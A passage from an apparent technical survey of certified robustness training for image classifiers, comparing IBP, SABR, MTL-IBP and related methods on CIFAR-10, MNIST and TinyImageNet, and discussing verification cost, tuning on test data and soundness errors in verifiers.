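At both radii, tighter networks have lower standard accuracy, but the ranking by certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP-R's certified accuracy is 4.3 points higher than SABR's, and its tightness is less than a fifth of SABR's. At 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy is 3.3 points higher than IBP-R's, and even plain IBP beats IBP-R.

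The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so differences in tuning and verification may account for part of these gaps. The change in the gaps between the two radii is more informative, because it is in the same direction for COLT and IBP-R, and plain IBP also improves relative to both as the radius grows. De Palma's comparisons of IBP-R with MTL-IBP on CNN7 show the same trend.

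The COLT results add to the earlier evidence that tightness alone does not determine how much accuracy a method loses. At 8/255, going from PGD to COLT lowers standard accuracy by 17.6 points, while tightness rises only from 0.007 to 0.057. Going from COLT to SABR lowers accuracy by another 3.5 points, although tightness rises to 0.950. COLT does not use interval bounds, so something other than pressure on those bounds must cause most of the accuracy loss at the larger radius in this table.

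### Certified accuracy against tightness

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues examined whether less regularization produces better certified networks by plotting certified accuracy against tightness for the tuned CNN7 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

At the small radii, tightness and certified accuracy had a perfect negative correlation, and the networks with the highest certified accuracy had tightness close to zero. Similarly, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ranking all six certified training methods by IBP certificates gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by MN-BaB certificates. For example, IBP certifies 54.22% of images for the IBP-trained network but only 0.62% for the MTL-IBP network, while MN-BaB certifies 55.99% and 64.41%, respectively.

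The result is stronger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, averaging over three random seeds does not change how the methods rank by certified accuracy. On MNIST at 0.1, the six methods are within about 0.3 points of each other, and averaging over seeds moves SABR ahead of STAPS, so a perfect correlation there depends partly on which training run the plot includes.

The correlation also cannot hold for networks with arbitrarily loose bounds, since PGD training leaves the bounds even looser and produces almost no certificates. Training must still tighten the bounds somewhat, even at small radii.

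At the large radii, the correlation does not hold. The loosest network is not necessarily the best, and networks with similar tightness can differ considerably in certified accuracy. All the networks are much tighter than those trained for small radii. Mao and colleagues conclude that reducing regularization is crucial, but that doing it badly can lower certified accuracy, especially when ε is large.

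### The lead after retuning

Earlier papers usually compared a new, carefully tuned loss with published figures for IBP. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues tuned IBP as well, and it often improved on older results by as much as earlier papers had credited to new losses. At 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from the published 52.85% to 55.99%.

| Setting | IBP, standard and certified | MTL-IBP, standard and certified | MTL-IBP's lead in points |
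|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49%, 55.99% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 11.3, 8.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77%, 19.82% | 35.97%, 27.73% | 9.2, 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51%, 35.28% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 5.8, 0.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54%, 93.80% | 98.74%, 93.90% | 0.2, 0.1 |

The advantage at the two small radii is far too large to be noise. At 2/255, for example, average certified accuracy over three seeds is 64.00% for MTL-IBP (standard deviation 0.37 points) and 55.32% for IBP (0.68 points).

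At 8/255, the averages are 35.23% and 34.99%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. SABR, TAPS and STAPS average between 34.89% and 35.32%, so no method clearly wins on certified accuracy. MTL-IBP still clearly leads by about 5 points in average standard accuracy. At this radius in CTBench, a weaker loss therefore improved standard accuracy but left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

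On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's published certified error (the share of images without a certificate) was 6.90%, compared with 6.38% for the best newer methods, a relative difference of 8.2%. After tuning, IBP reached 6.20% and TAPS 6.05%. The relative difference fell to 2.5%, which amounts to 15 of the 10,000 test images.

Tuning accounts for most of IBP's improvement in this setting. With the published settings, the new code reached 93.18% certified accuracy, close to the published 93.10%. Tuning raised it to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that they cannot cleanly separate the effects of tuning and the new code in general, because their corrections to batch normalization also allowed settings that older code could not use.

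### Comparing whole trade-offs

A table with one network per method can still mislead, because a researcher can change which method looks better by choosing a different λ or α. If one network has higher standard accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, neither is better for every user. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one.

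Kaulen and colleagues searched for the front of each method in four steps:

1. An optimizer chose all the training settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the warm-up, the training radius, the strength of the attack, and the weights in the loss. It began with 10 random choices.
2. After each trial, it updated two statistical models, one predicting standard accuracy and the other certified accuracy. It then tried the settings that it expected to extend the front the most.
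3. It ran 100 trials with each of three random seeds and merged the resulting fronts. To save computation, it estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN.
4. α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of networks from the merged front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

Each method had the same number of trials. The search excluded networks of little practical interest, such as those below 60% standard or 40% certified accuracy at 2/255. The table shows the two ends of each CIFAR-10 front, listing standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

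| Method | 2/255, highest standard | 2/255, highest certified | 8/255, highest standard | 8/255, highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26%, 54.29% | 69.18%, 55.99% | 62.20%, 28.33% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49%, 54.13% | 76.33%, 60.94% | 61.43%, 28.72% | 49.73%, 34.78% |
| SABR | 83.10%, 60.03% | 79.90%, 64.49% | 59.12%, 28.68% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54%, 62.82% | 79.10%, 64.61% | 58.82%, 32.55% | 51.87%, 35.74% |

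Kaulen and colleagues then merged the four fronts into one joint front per setting. At 2/255, the joint front contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR does best when standard accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. The TinyImageNet front also contains only networks trained with these two methods.

At 8/255, the networks with the highest standard accuracy come from IBP and CROWN-IBP, while SABR and MTL-IBP offer better trade-offs when certified accuracy matters more. The differences are modest throughout, and the highest certified accuracies of the four methods lie within one point of each other. One tuned IBP network reaches 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, compared with 54.18% and 35.27% for a similar MTL-IBP network. MTL-IBP's lead in standard accuracy is therefore 1.6 points, down from 5.8 in CTBench.

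On MNIST at 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the joint front with very similar results. Kaulen and colleagues infer from this that IBP-based training has probably reached its limit on that benchmark. They also conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since IBP training was introduced. That conclusion applies only to IBP-based methods, since SortNet had already reached a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

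In their ICML 2026 summary, Kaulen and colleagues say that poor settings had led earlier evaluations to underestimate the older methods in particular. The clearest case at 2/255 is CROWN-IBP, whose best certified accuracy rises from 57.11% in CTBench to 60.94%, halving its gap to MTL-IBP.

### Which version of IBP does well at 8/255

The IBP result at 8/255 is not clear evidence for sound losses, because these networks were trained on a mixture of the IBP loss and the ordinary loss, and that mixture is not strictly sound. In the IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for 8/255, the ordinary loss still has roughly half to three quarters of the weight once the radius reaches its full size.

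IBP mixed with the ordinary loss does about as well as IBP mixed with an adversarial loss, which is better evidence that the attack adds little at this radius. De Palma and colleagues' experiment with CC-IBP fits this, since removing the attack lowered certified accuracy far less at 8/255 than at 2/255.

The best settings for CROWN-IBP also depend on the radius. Its loss can switch gradually from the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds to plain IBP bounds during training. The settings with the highest certified accuracy keep most of the weight on the tighter bounds at 2/255, but end with almost all of it on plain IBP at 8/255. Looser bounds regularize the network more strongly, so this agrees with the shift in λ and α.

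Two features of the search could affect the comparison between methods. First, the search capped λ and α at 0.5, which excluded the λ = 0.7 that worked best for SABR in CTBench at 8/255, so it may underestimate SABR's certified accuracy there. Second, the search relied on CROWN estimates, which favors tighter networks because CROWN cannot certify many images that branch and bound can.

This second problem is worse at 2/255. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the front, the rank correlation between the CROWN estimate and the final certified accuracy was 0.33 at 2/255 and 0.98 at 8/255. The search may have missed some weakly regularized networks that would do well at the smaller radius. If so, including them would widen the gap at 2/255 between the older methods and SABR or MTL-IBP.

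### Tuning on the test images

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their accuracy on the test images and then report accuracy on the same images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to make the results comparable with earlier work, but they call the practice clearly problematic. A search over hundreds of settings tends to pick some that happen to suit those images.

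To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning and used the test images only for the final evaluation. The front from tuning on the test set was strictly better for every method at 2/255 and better almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images.

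Setting aside a fifth of the training images may also explain some of the drop, because it leaves less data for training unless the final networks were retrained on the full set. The comparison shows that the usual protocol gives higher scores, but it may not isolate how much of the difference comes from tuning the settings on the test images.

The inflation matters most when the differences between methods are small. On 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy of 35% has a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of images alone. Training adds further variation, and Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points across three seeds. They evaluated each setting only once during the search, so a setting could reach the front by chance. When they retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some of the networks were no longer on the front.

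They therefore treat differences from earlier results as significant only above 0.5 points. By that standard, MTL-IBP's lead of 0.1 points over IBP at 8/255 in CTBench is not significant. Its lead of more than 8 points at 2/255 is far larger than these sources of error could plausibly explain.

### Why larger radii might be different

No experiment has established why weaker regularization stops producing more certificates at large radii. The most common explanation is that networks need more regularization there to remain verifiable. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues suggest this after observing that IBP performs well at larger radii and that other methods improve on it only slightly. A larger box makes more neurons unstable and loosens every bound, so even branch and bound may need the network to be fairly tight. In that case, the best values of λ and α would move toward the IBP end of their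 range, where the newer losses are too similar to IBP to outperform it by much.

The settings found by tuning fit this explanation. So does the finding that training IBP at a radius larger than the target tends to raise its certified accuracy at 8/255. In Kaulen and colleagues' search, the IBP network with the highest certified accuracy was trained at 11.7/255. These results show that stronger regularization accompanies more certificates, but not whether it makes the networks easier to verify or more robust.

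The second possibility deserves attention because the verifier leaves less than 1% of images undecided at 8/255 for every certified training method in CTBench. Nearly all the images that these networks fail on are ones where they are not robust. Weakly regularized networks may instead be more robust at this radius than a verifier can prove.

On CNN7 at 8/255, the adversarial training method EDAC reaches 78.95% standard and 42.48% adversarial accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches 54.28% and 36.02%. The architecture can therefore represent networks with much higher standard accuracy than MTL-IBP produces. These networks are probably also more robust, although a stronger attack might lower EDAC's adversarial accuracy. It is not known whether any of them could be verified.

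Some images may be too hard to certify at the larger radius. In CTBench, 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had no certificate from any of the six certified training methods at 8/255, compared with 2,350 at 2/255. If the methods failed independently, we would expect only 766 and 35 such images, respectively. The methods thus tend to fail on the same images, which suggests that some images are harder for all of them.

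Difficulty alone cannot explain the limit of about 35%. At 8/255, the best single network has certificates on 35.4% of the images, but 47.9% have a certificate from at least one of the six networks, so many images that one network fails on can be certified with another. Perhaps CNN7 lacks the capacity to handle all of them at once, but the evidence for this is weak. When Mao and colleagues doubled CNN7's width at 8/255, certified accuracy rose by only 0.8 points with SABR and did not rise with IBP.

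An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Tightness depends mainly on λε, the size of SABR's small box, so researchers could keep that size fixed while raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255. If the verifier then left many more images undecided, verifiability would be the main obstacle. If attacks succeeded on those images instead, the networks would lack robustness, and a better verifier would not help.

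## What is given up when the training loss is unsound

Unsound losses yield many more certificates than IBP at small radii but hardly any more at large ones, so at large radii even a modest drawback could make a sound loss the better choice. The possible drawbacks are having no certificates during training, slower verification, dependence on an attack, and greater reliance on complicated verification software.

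### Certificates during training

An IBP loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, proves that the network is robust at that training image. With two classes, the converse also holds, because IBP certifies an image exactly when the lower limit on its margin is positive, the criterion Wang and colleagues use in their convergence proof. With ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and ln 10, or about 2.30, doesn't show whether IBP certifies the image, because the lower limits on all nine margins may be slightly positive or one may be negative.

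The threshold also gives a lower bound on the fraction of training images that IBP certifies. If the IBP loss averages 0.1 over the training set at fixed weights, at most about 14% of the images (0.1/0.69) can have a loss of ln 2 or more, so IBP certifies at least 85% of the images.

Most unsound losses have no threshold below which the loss proves robustness. In the earlier example with two dips, the SABR loss was only 0.31 although the network made an error inside the box. The CC-IBP loss can fall to 0.00015 while IBP's lower bound on the margin is −2. MTL-IBP is a partial exception. Its loss is always at least α times the IBP loss, so a value below α ln 2 proves robustness. This threshold is 0.35 with α = 0.5, but only 0.003 with α = 0.004.

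These training certificates have little practical value for image classifiers, since they cover only training images and are no longer valid after the next weight update. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues also use batch normalization, which normalizes each layer with statistics from the current batch during training, but the finished network uses statistics from the whole training population. Strictly speaking, even a sound loss in such a run applies to a slightly different network from the one people will use.

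A sound loss is more useful as a measure of progress. Methods such as MTL-IBP provide no metric for choosing the best version of the network, so Mao and colleagues average its weights from different points in training. Researchers can run a fast verifier on held-out images whatever the training loss, but the result may poorly predict what branch and bound will certify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the CROWN estimates that Kaulen and colleagues used ranked MTL-IBP networks poorly. Their rank correlation with final certified accuracy was higher for SABR (0.67), IBP (0.74) and CROWN-IBP (0.85). Each correlation comes from only 10 or 11 networks, so the exact values are uncertain.

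Certificates obtained during training matter more when the training boxes cover every input of interest, as they can in branch-and-bound training for control. In that case, one pass over all the boxes with fixed weights and sound bounds could complete the proof.

### The price of each certificate

An IBP check, which takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes through the network, is enough for nearly all the certificates of CTBench's IBP-trained network at 2/255. Nearly every certificate of the MTL-IBP network requires a verifier that needs more compute.

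Kaulen and colleagues timed α,β-CROWN on the networks from their search, using one Nvidia H100 GPU and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the average number of seconds per test image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 11.7 | 37.4 |

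At 2/255, verification took a total of 1,585 hours for the SABR networks and 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks, compared with 226 hours for the IBP networks. The search for good MTL-IBP settings took 237 hours for 300 training runs, so verifying the ten networks selected from it took more than five times as long as the search.

Undecided images account for much of this time because each one uses the full 1,000 seconds. If 4% of images remain undecided, they add 40 seconds to the average time per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total for SABR by a factor of about 7, to 227 hours, and the total for MTL-IBP by a factor of about 6, to 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues, however, describe the saving as more than tenfold.

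With the shorter time limit, nearly the same networks were on the Pareto fronts, but their certified accuracies were somewhat lower because the verifier had less time. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be 250 seconds, which roughly halved the verification time.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore urge researchers to aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of raising time limits to gain a few more certificates. They are concerned mainly with research, where high computing demands exclude groups without large clusters. Long time limits still raise published certified accuracies, but comparisons between methods mostly do not need them.

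Verification time matters more if a system has to certify each new image as it arrives. The correct class is then unknown, so a certificate can show only that the prediction stays the same throughout the box. An average of 47 seconds on a data-center GPU would be too slow for a camera in a moving vehicle, but two passes through the network would usually be fast enough. Frequent retraining also multiplies the verification time, because every new version of the network needs new proofs.

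Very fast checks allow certification at scales that are much harder to reach with branch and bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies a method that compares each margin with the most it could change within the perturbation radius. The check takes milliseconds per input, and Murray applied it to a test set of 500,000 inputs. At 47 seconds each, checking them all would take about nine months on one GPU. Murray also notes that recent work has applied this kind of certification to models with billions of parameters.

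However, IBP's speed advantage in the table disappears at 8/255, where its networks take slightly longer to verify than MTL-IBP's. Those IBP networks were trained on a mixture of the IBP loss and the ordinary loss, which probably made their bounds looser. A network trained only on the IBP loss might be faster to verify, but it would be less accurate than one trained on the tuned mixture.

Low-compute verifiers such as IBP also depend on tight bounds, and an unsound loss can produce these if its λ or α is large enough. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, give an example on PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network. Its IBP loss before training was more than 10¹⁰ times as large as that of the shallower convolutional networks, and they could not directly apply pure IBP training, which uses a sound loss. Exp-IBP, an unsound loss tuned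 here for tight bounds, reached almost 20% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with IBP as the verifier. MTL-IBP did not reach a meaningful figure, so the form of the unsound loss mattered.

### When the attack misses

Every recent unsound loss relies on an attack, and training can go wrong if the attack is weak. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every coordinate by the full radius ε in the direction that raises the loss. It always ends at a corner of the box and never tests the inputs in between.

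For example, suppose a network has one input x and the margin

2 − 6x + 12 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

The image is at x = 0, where the margin is 2, and ε = 1. The margin falls as x rises from 0, so FGSM jumps to x = 1, where the margin is again 2 and the loss is only 0.13. FGSM skips the worst point, x = 0.5, where the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31. An attack with many small steps would end near that point.

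Training on the FGSM loss does little to remove this dip, and can even create such dips by correcting only the corners. In catastrophic overfitting, an extreme form of this failure, the network remains robust to the single-step attack while its accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to about zero.

An interval term can counteract the problem because it covers the whole box. In the example, IBP's lower bound on the margin is −4 and its loss is 4.02. MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 and an FGSM attack has a loss of 0.52, four times the FGSM loss. Most of that loss comes from the interval term, which penalizes the steep slopes on both sides of the dip even though the attack missed the dip.

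De Palma and colleagues tested this on PreActResNet18. With FGSM alone on CIFAR-10, robustness to multi-step attacks collapsed about halfway through the 30 training epochs at 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP both prevented the collapse when their coefficients were large enough. So did ForwAbs, a simpler method that adds the following penalty to the adversarial loss:

penalty = λ × the sum of the entries of 2ε|W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁|**1**

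Here **1** is a vector of ones, and λ is the weight of the penalty, not SABR's subselection ratio. The penalty is the width of the layer-wise box for a deep linear network, so it ignores any narrowing by the ReLUs. It needs one extra pass through the network, about half as much computation as IBP.

The protection was not reliable on every dataset. De Palma and colleagues also tested N-FGSM, a stronger single-step attack that adds random noise before its step. On CIFAR-100, all three methods prevented the collapse at large radii, but coefficients tuned for 24/255 greatly reduced robustness at smaller radii. On SVHN, N-FGSM did not collapse by itself, but adding MTL-IBP's interval term caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the loss being extremely sensitive to α on deep networks, where a small α has almost no effect and a larger one makes the loss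 explode.

Pure IBP training doesn't use an attack, so it cannot overfit to one. This helped at large radii on CNN7 with a longer training schedule. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, averaged over five runs.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% |
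| IBP | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% |

At 24/255, the sound loss produced a more robust network than any of these attacks did, and IBP could certify nearly all of that robustness. This is better evidence for soundness than the comparisons at 8/255, although the networks were wrong or vulnerable on more than 80% of images. The sound loss had no such advantage on CIFAR-100 at 24/255, where IBP reached 3.8% and ten-step PGD reached 6.2%.

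At 8/255, the largest radius in the usual CIFAR-10 tests, even N-FGSM without an interval term did not collapse on CNN7. Catastrophic overfitting therefore probably does not explain why the gains from unsound losses are small at that radius.

Mao and colleagues offer a reason why weak attacks often suffice in certified training. Each neuron that switches on or off within the box usually adds a boundary between linear pieces of the network. A gradient describes only the piece where the attack is, so an attack can more easily miss the worst-case input when the box contains many pieces. In CTBench, the certifiably trained networks had far fewer switching neurons at their training radius than the adversarially trained ones. IBP achieved this without training on attacks.

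Fewer pieces make the attack easier, and a more accurate attack makes the unsound loss less likely to miss an error. This is consistent with the finding that single-step and multi-step attacks give similar results with MTL-IBP, but it doesn't prove that having fewer pieces is the cause, since the interval term also corrects some errors directly. The usual warm-up also helps, because training begins with tiny boxes, in which the network is almost linear and one attack step is close to optimal.

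Very strong attacks can nevertheless miss a network's errors. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 of these errors that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps could find. The networks had at most 75 inputs, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so an error does not require a huge input space to escape detection.

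A sound loss would have revealed these errors, because the worst-case loss, and therefore every sound loss, is at least ln 2 whenever any point in the box is misclassified. But Zhou and colleagues had to train specifically for hidden errors, keeping the wrong class only slightly ahead at each chosen point. In two networks they examined, the errors lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary. Ordinary training has no such objective, so these networks show only that hidden errors are possible.

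If an attack misses an error during training, certified accuracy may suffer, but a correct verifier will still not issue a false certificate.

### Errors in verifiers

Zhou and colleagues built their hidden errors to test verifiers, because any claim to have proved robustness at one of those images must be false. They found false proofs from three well-known tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

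The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library they use to compute bounds. It treated every average-pooling layer as if it moved its window by exactly the window's width, and gave invalid bounds without warning when a network's layers did not. On two of the test networks, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported robustness at all ten images with hidden errors when it split on neurons. The developers have since fixed the bug.

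None of the verifiers gave a false proof on the networks that used only convolutional or fully connected layers with ReLUs. CNN7 has no pooling layers, so this bug does not threaten its published certificates. The bug still matters for sound losses, because Kaulen and colleagues use auto_LiRPA both to compute their training bounds and, through α,β-CROWN, to verify the results. If one library does both calculations, a low training loss does not independently confirm the final proof.

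Ladner and colleagues explain that the correct answer in competitions is generally unknown, so when tools' results differ, the tool that reports a counterexample must produce it. A false proof can therefore go unpenalized if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that exceeded the stated limits within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly. If the outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

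The gap between the exact arithmetic of a proof and the rounded arithmetic of a deployed network can have more serious effects. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build neurons that detect how a computer is running the network. They added one to an MNIST classifier so that it changed the predictions only in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Each of the eight verifiers they tested, including MN-BaB and β-CROWN, missed a backdoor triggered by a precision other than its own. All eight also missed a backdoor that depended on an unusual order of addition.

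Using IBP as the verifier does not automatically solve this problem. Szász and colleagues prove that IBP's bounds enclose the rounded result if IBP follows the same order of operations as the deployed network and rounds its bounds outwards. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, the bounds may be wrong. A sound training loss computed in the same way has the same weakness.

How much rounding matters depends on who supplied the weights. Murray examined a formally verified certifier that computed in exact arithmetic, with perturbations measured by straight-line distance. Murray searched for false certificates on ordinary MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found none for test images at the usual radii. Murray then added one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. These two changes almost cancel in exact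 arithmetic, but they greatly magnify rounding errors.

The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, yet 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. Rounding is therefore a small concern for normally trained networks at standard radii, but a serious one if an untrusted party can alter the weights. Murray's remedy calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere within the radius, and certifies an input only if its margins are large enough to cover that movement as well.

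IBP-trained networks also depend on a verifier for their certificates on new images, so a sound loss does not remove any of these risks. But the verifier can be much simpler, which makes it easier to inspect and to prove correct. IBP needs only the two interval rules and careful rounding, while α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation, bound optimization, branch and bound, additional constraints and, for some smaller networks, an external solver.

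At 2/255, an IBP-trained network is therefore the better choice for someone who trusts only an IBP verifier. MTL-IBP gets more certificates with branch and bound, but relying on them means trusting much more code. Verifiers that output a proof for a separate, simpler program to check could reduce the amount of code that has to be trusted. Zhou and colleagues note that such verifiers exist, but that the approach is tied to particular tools and cannot check the results of most others.
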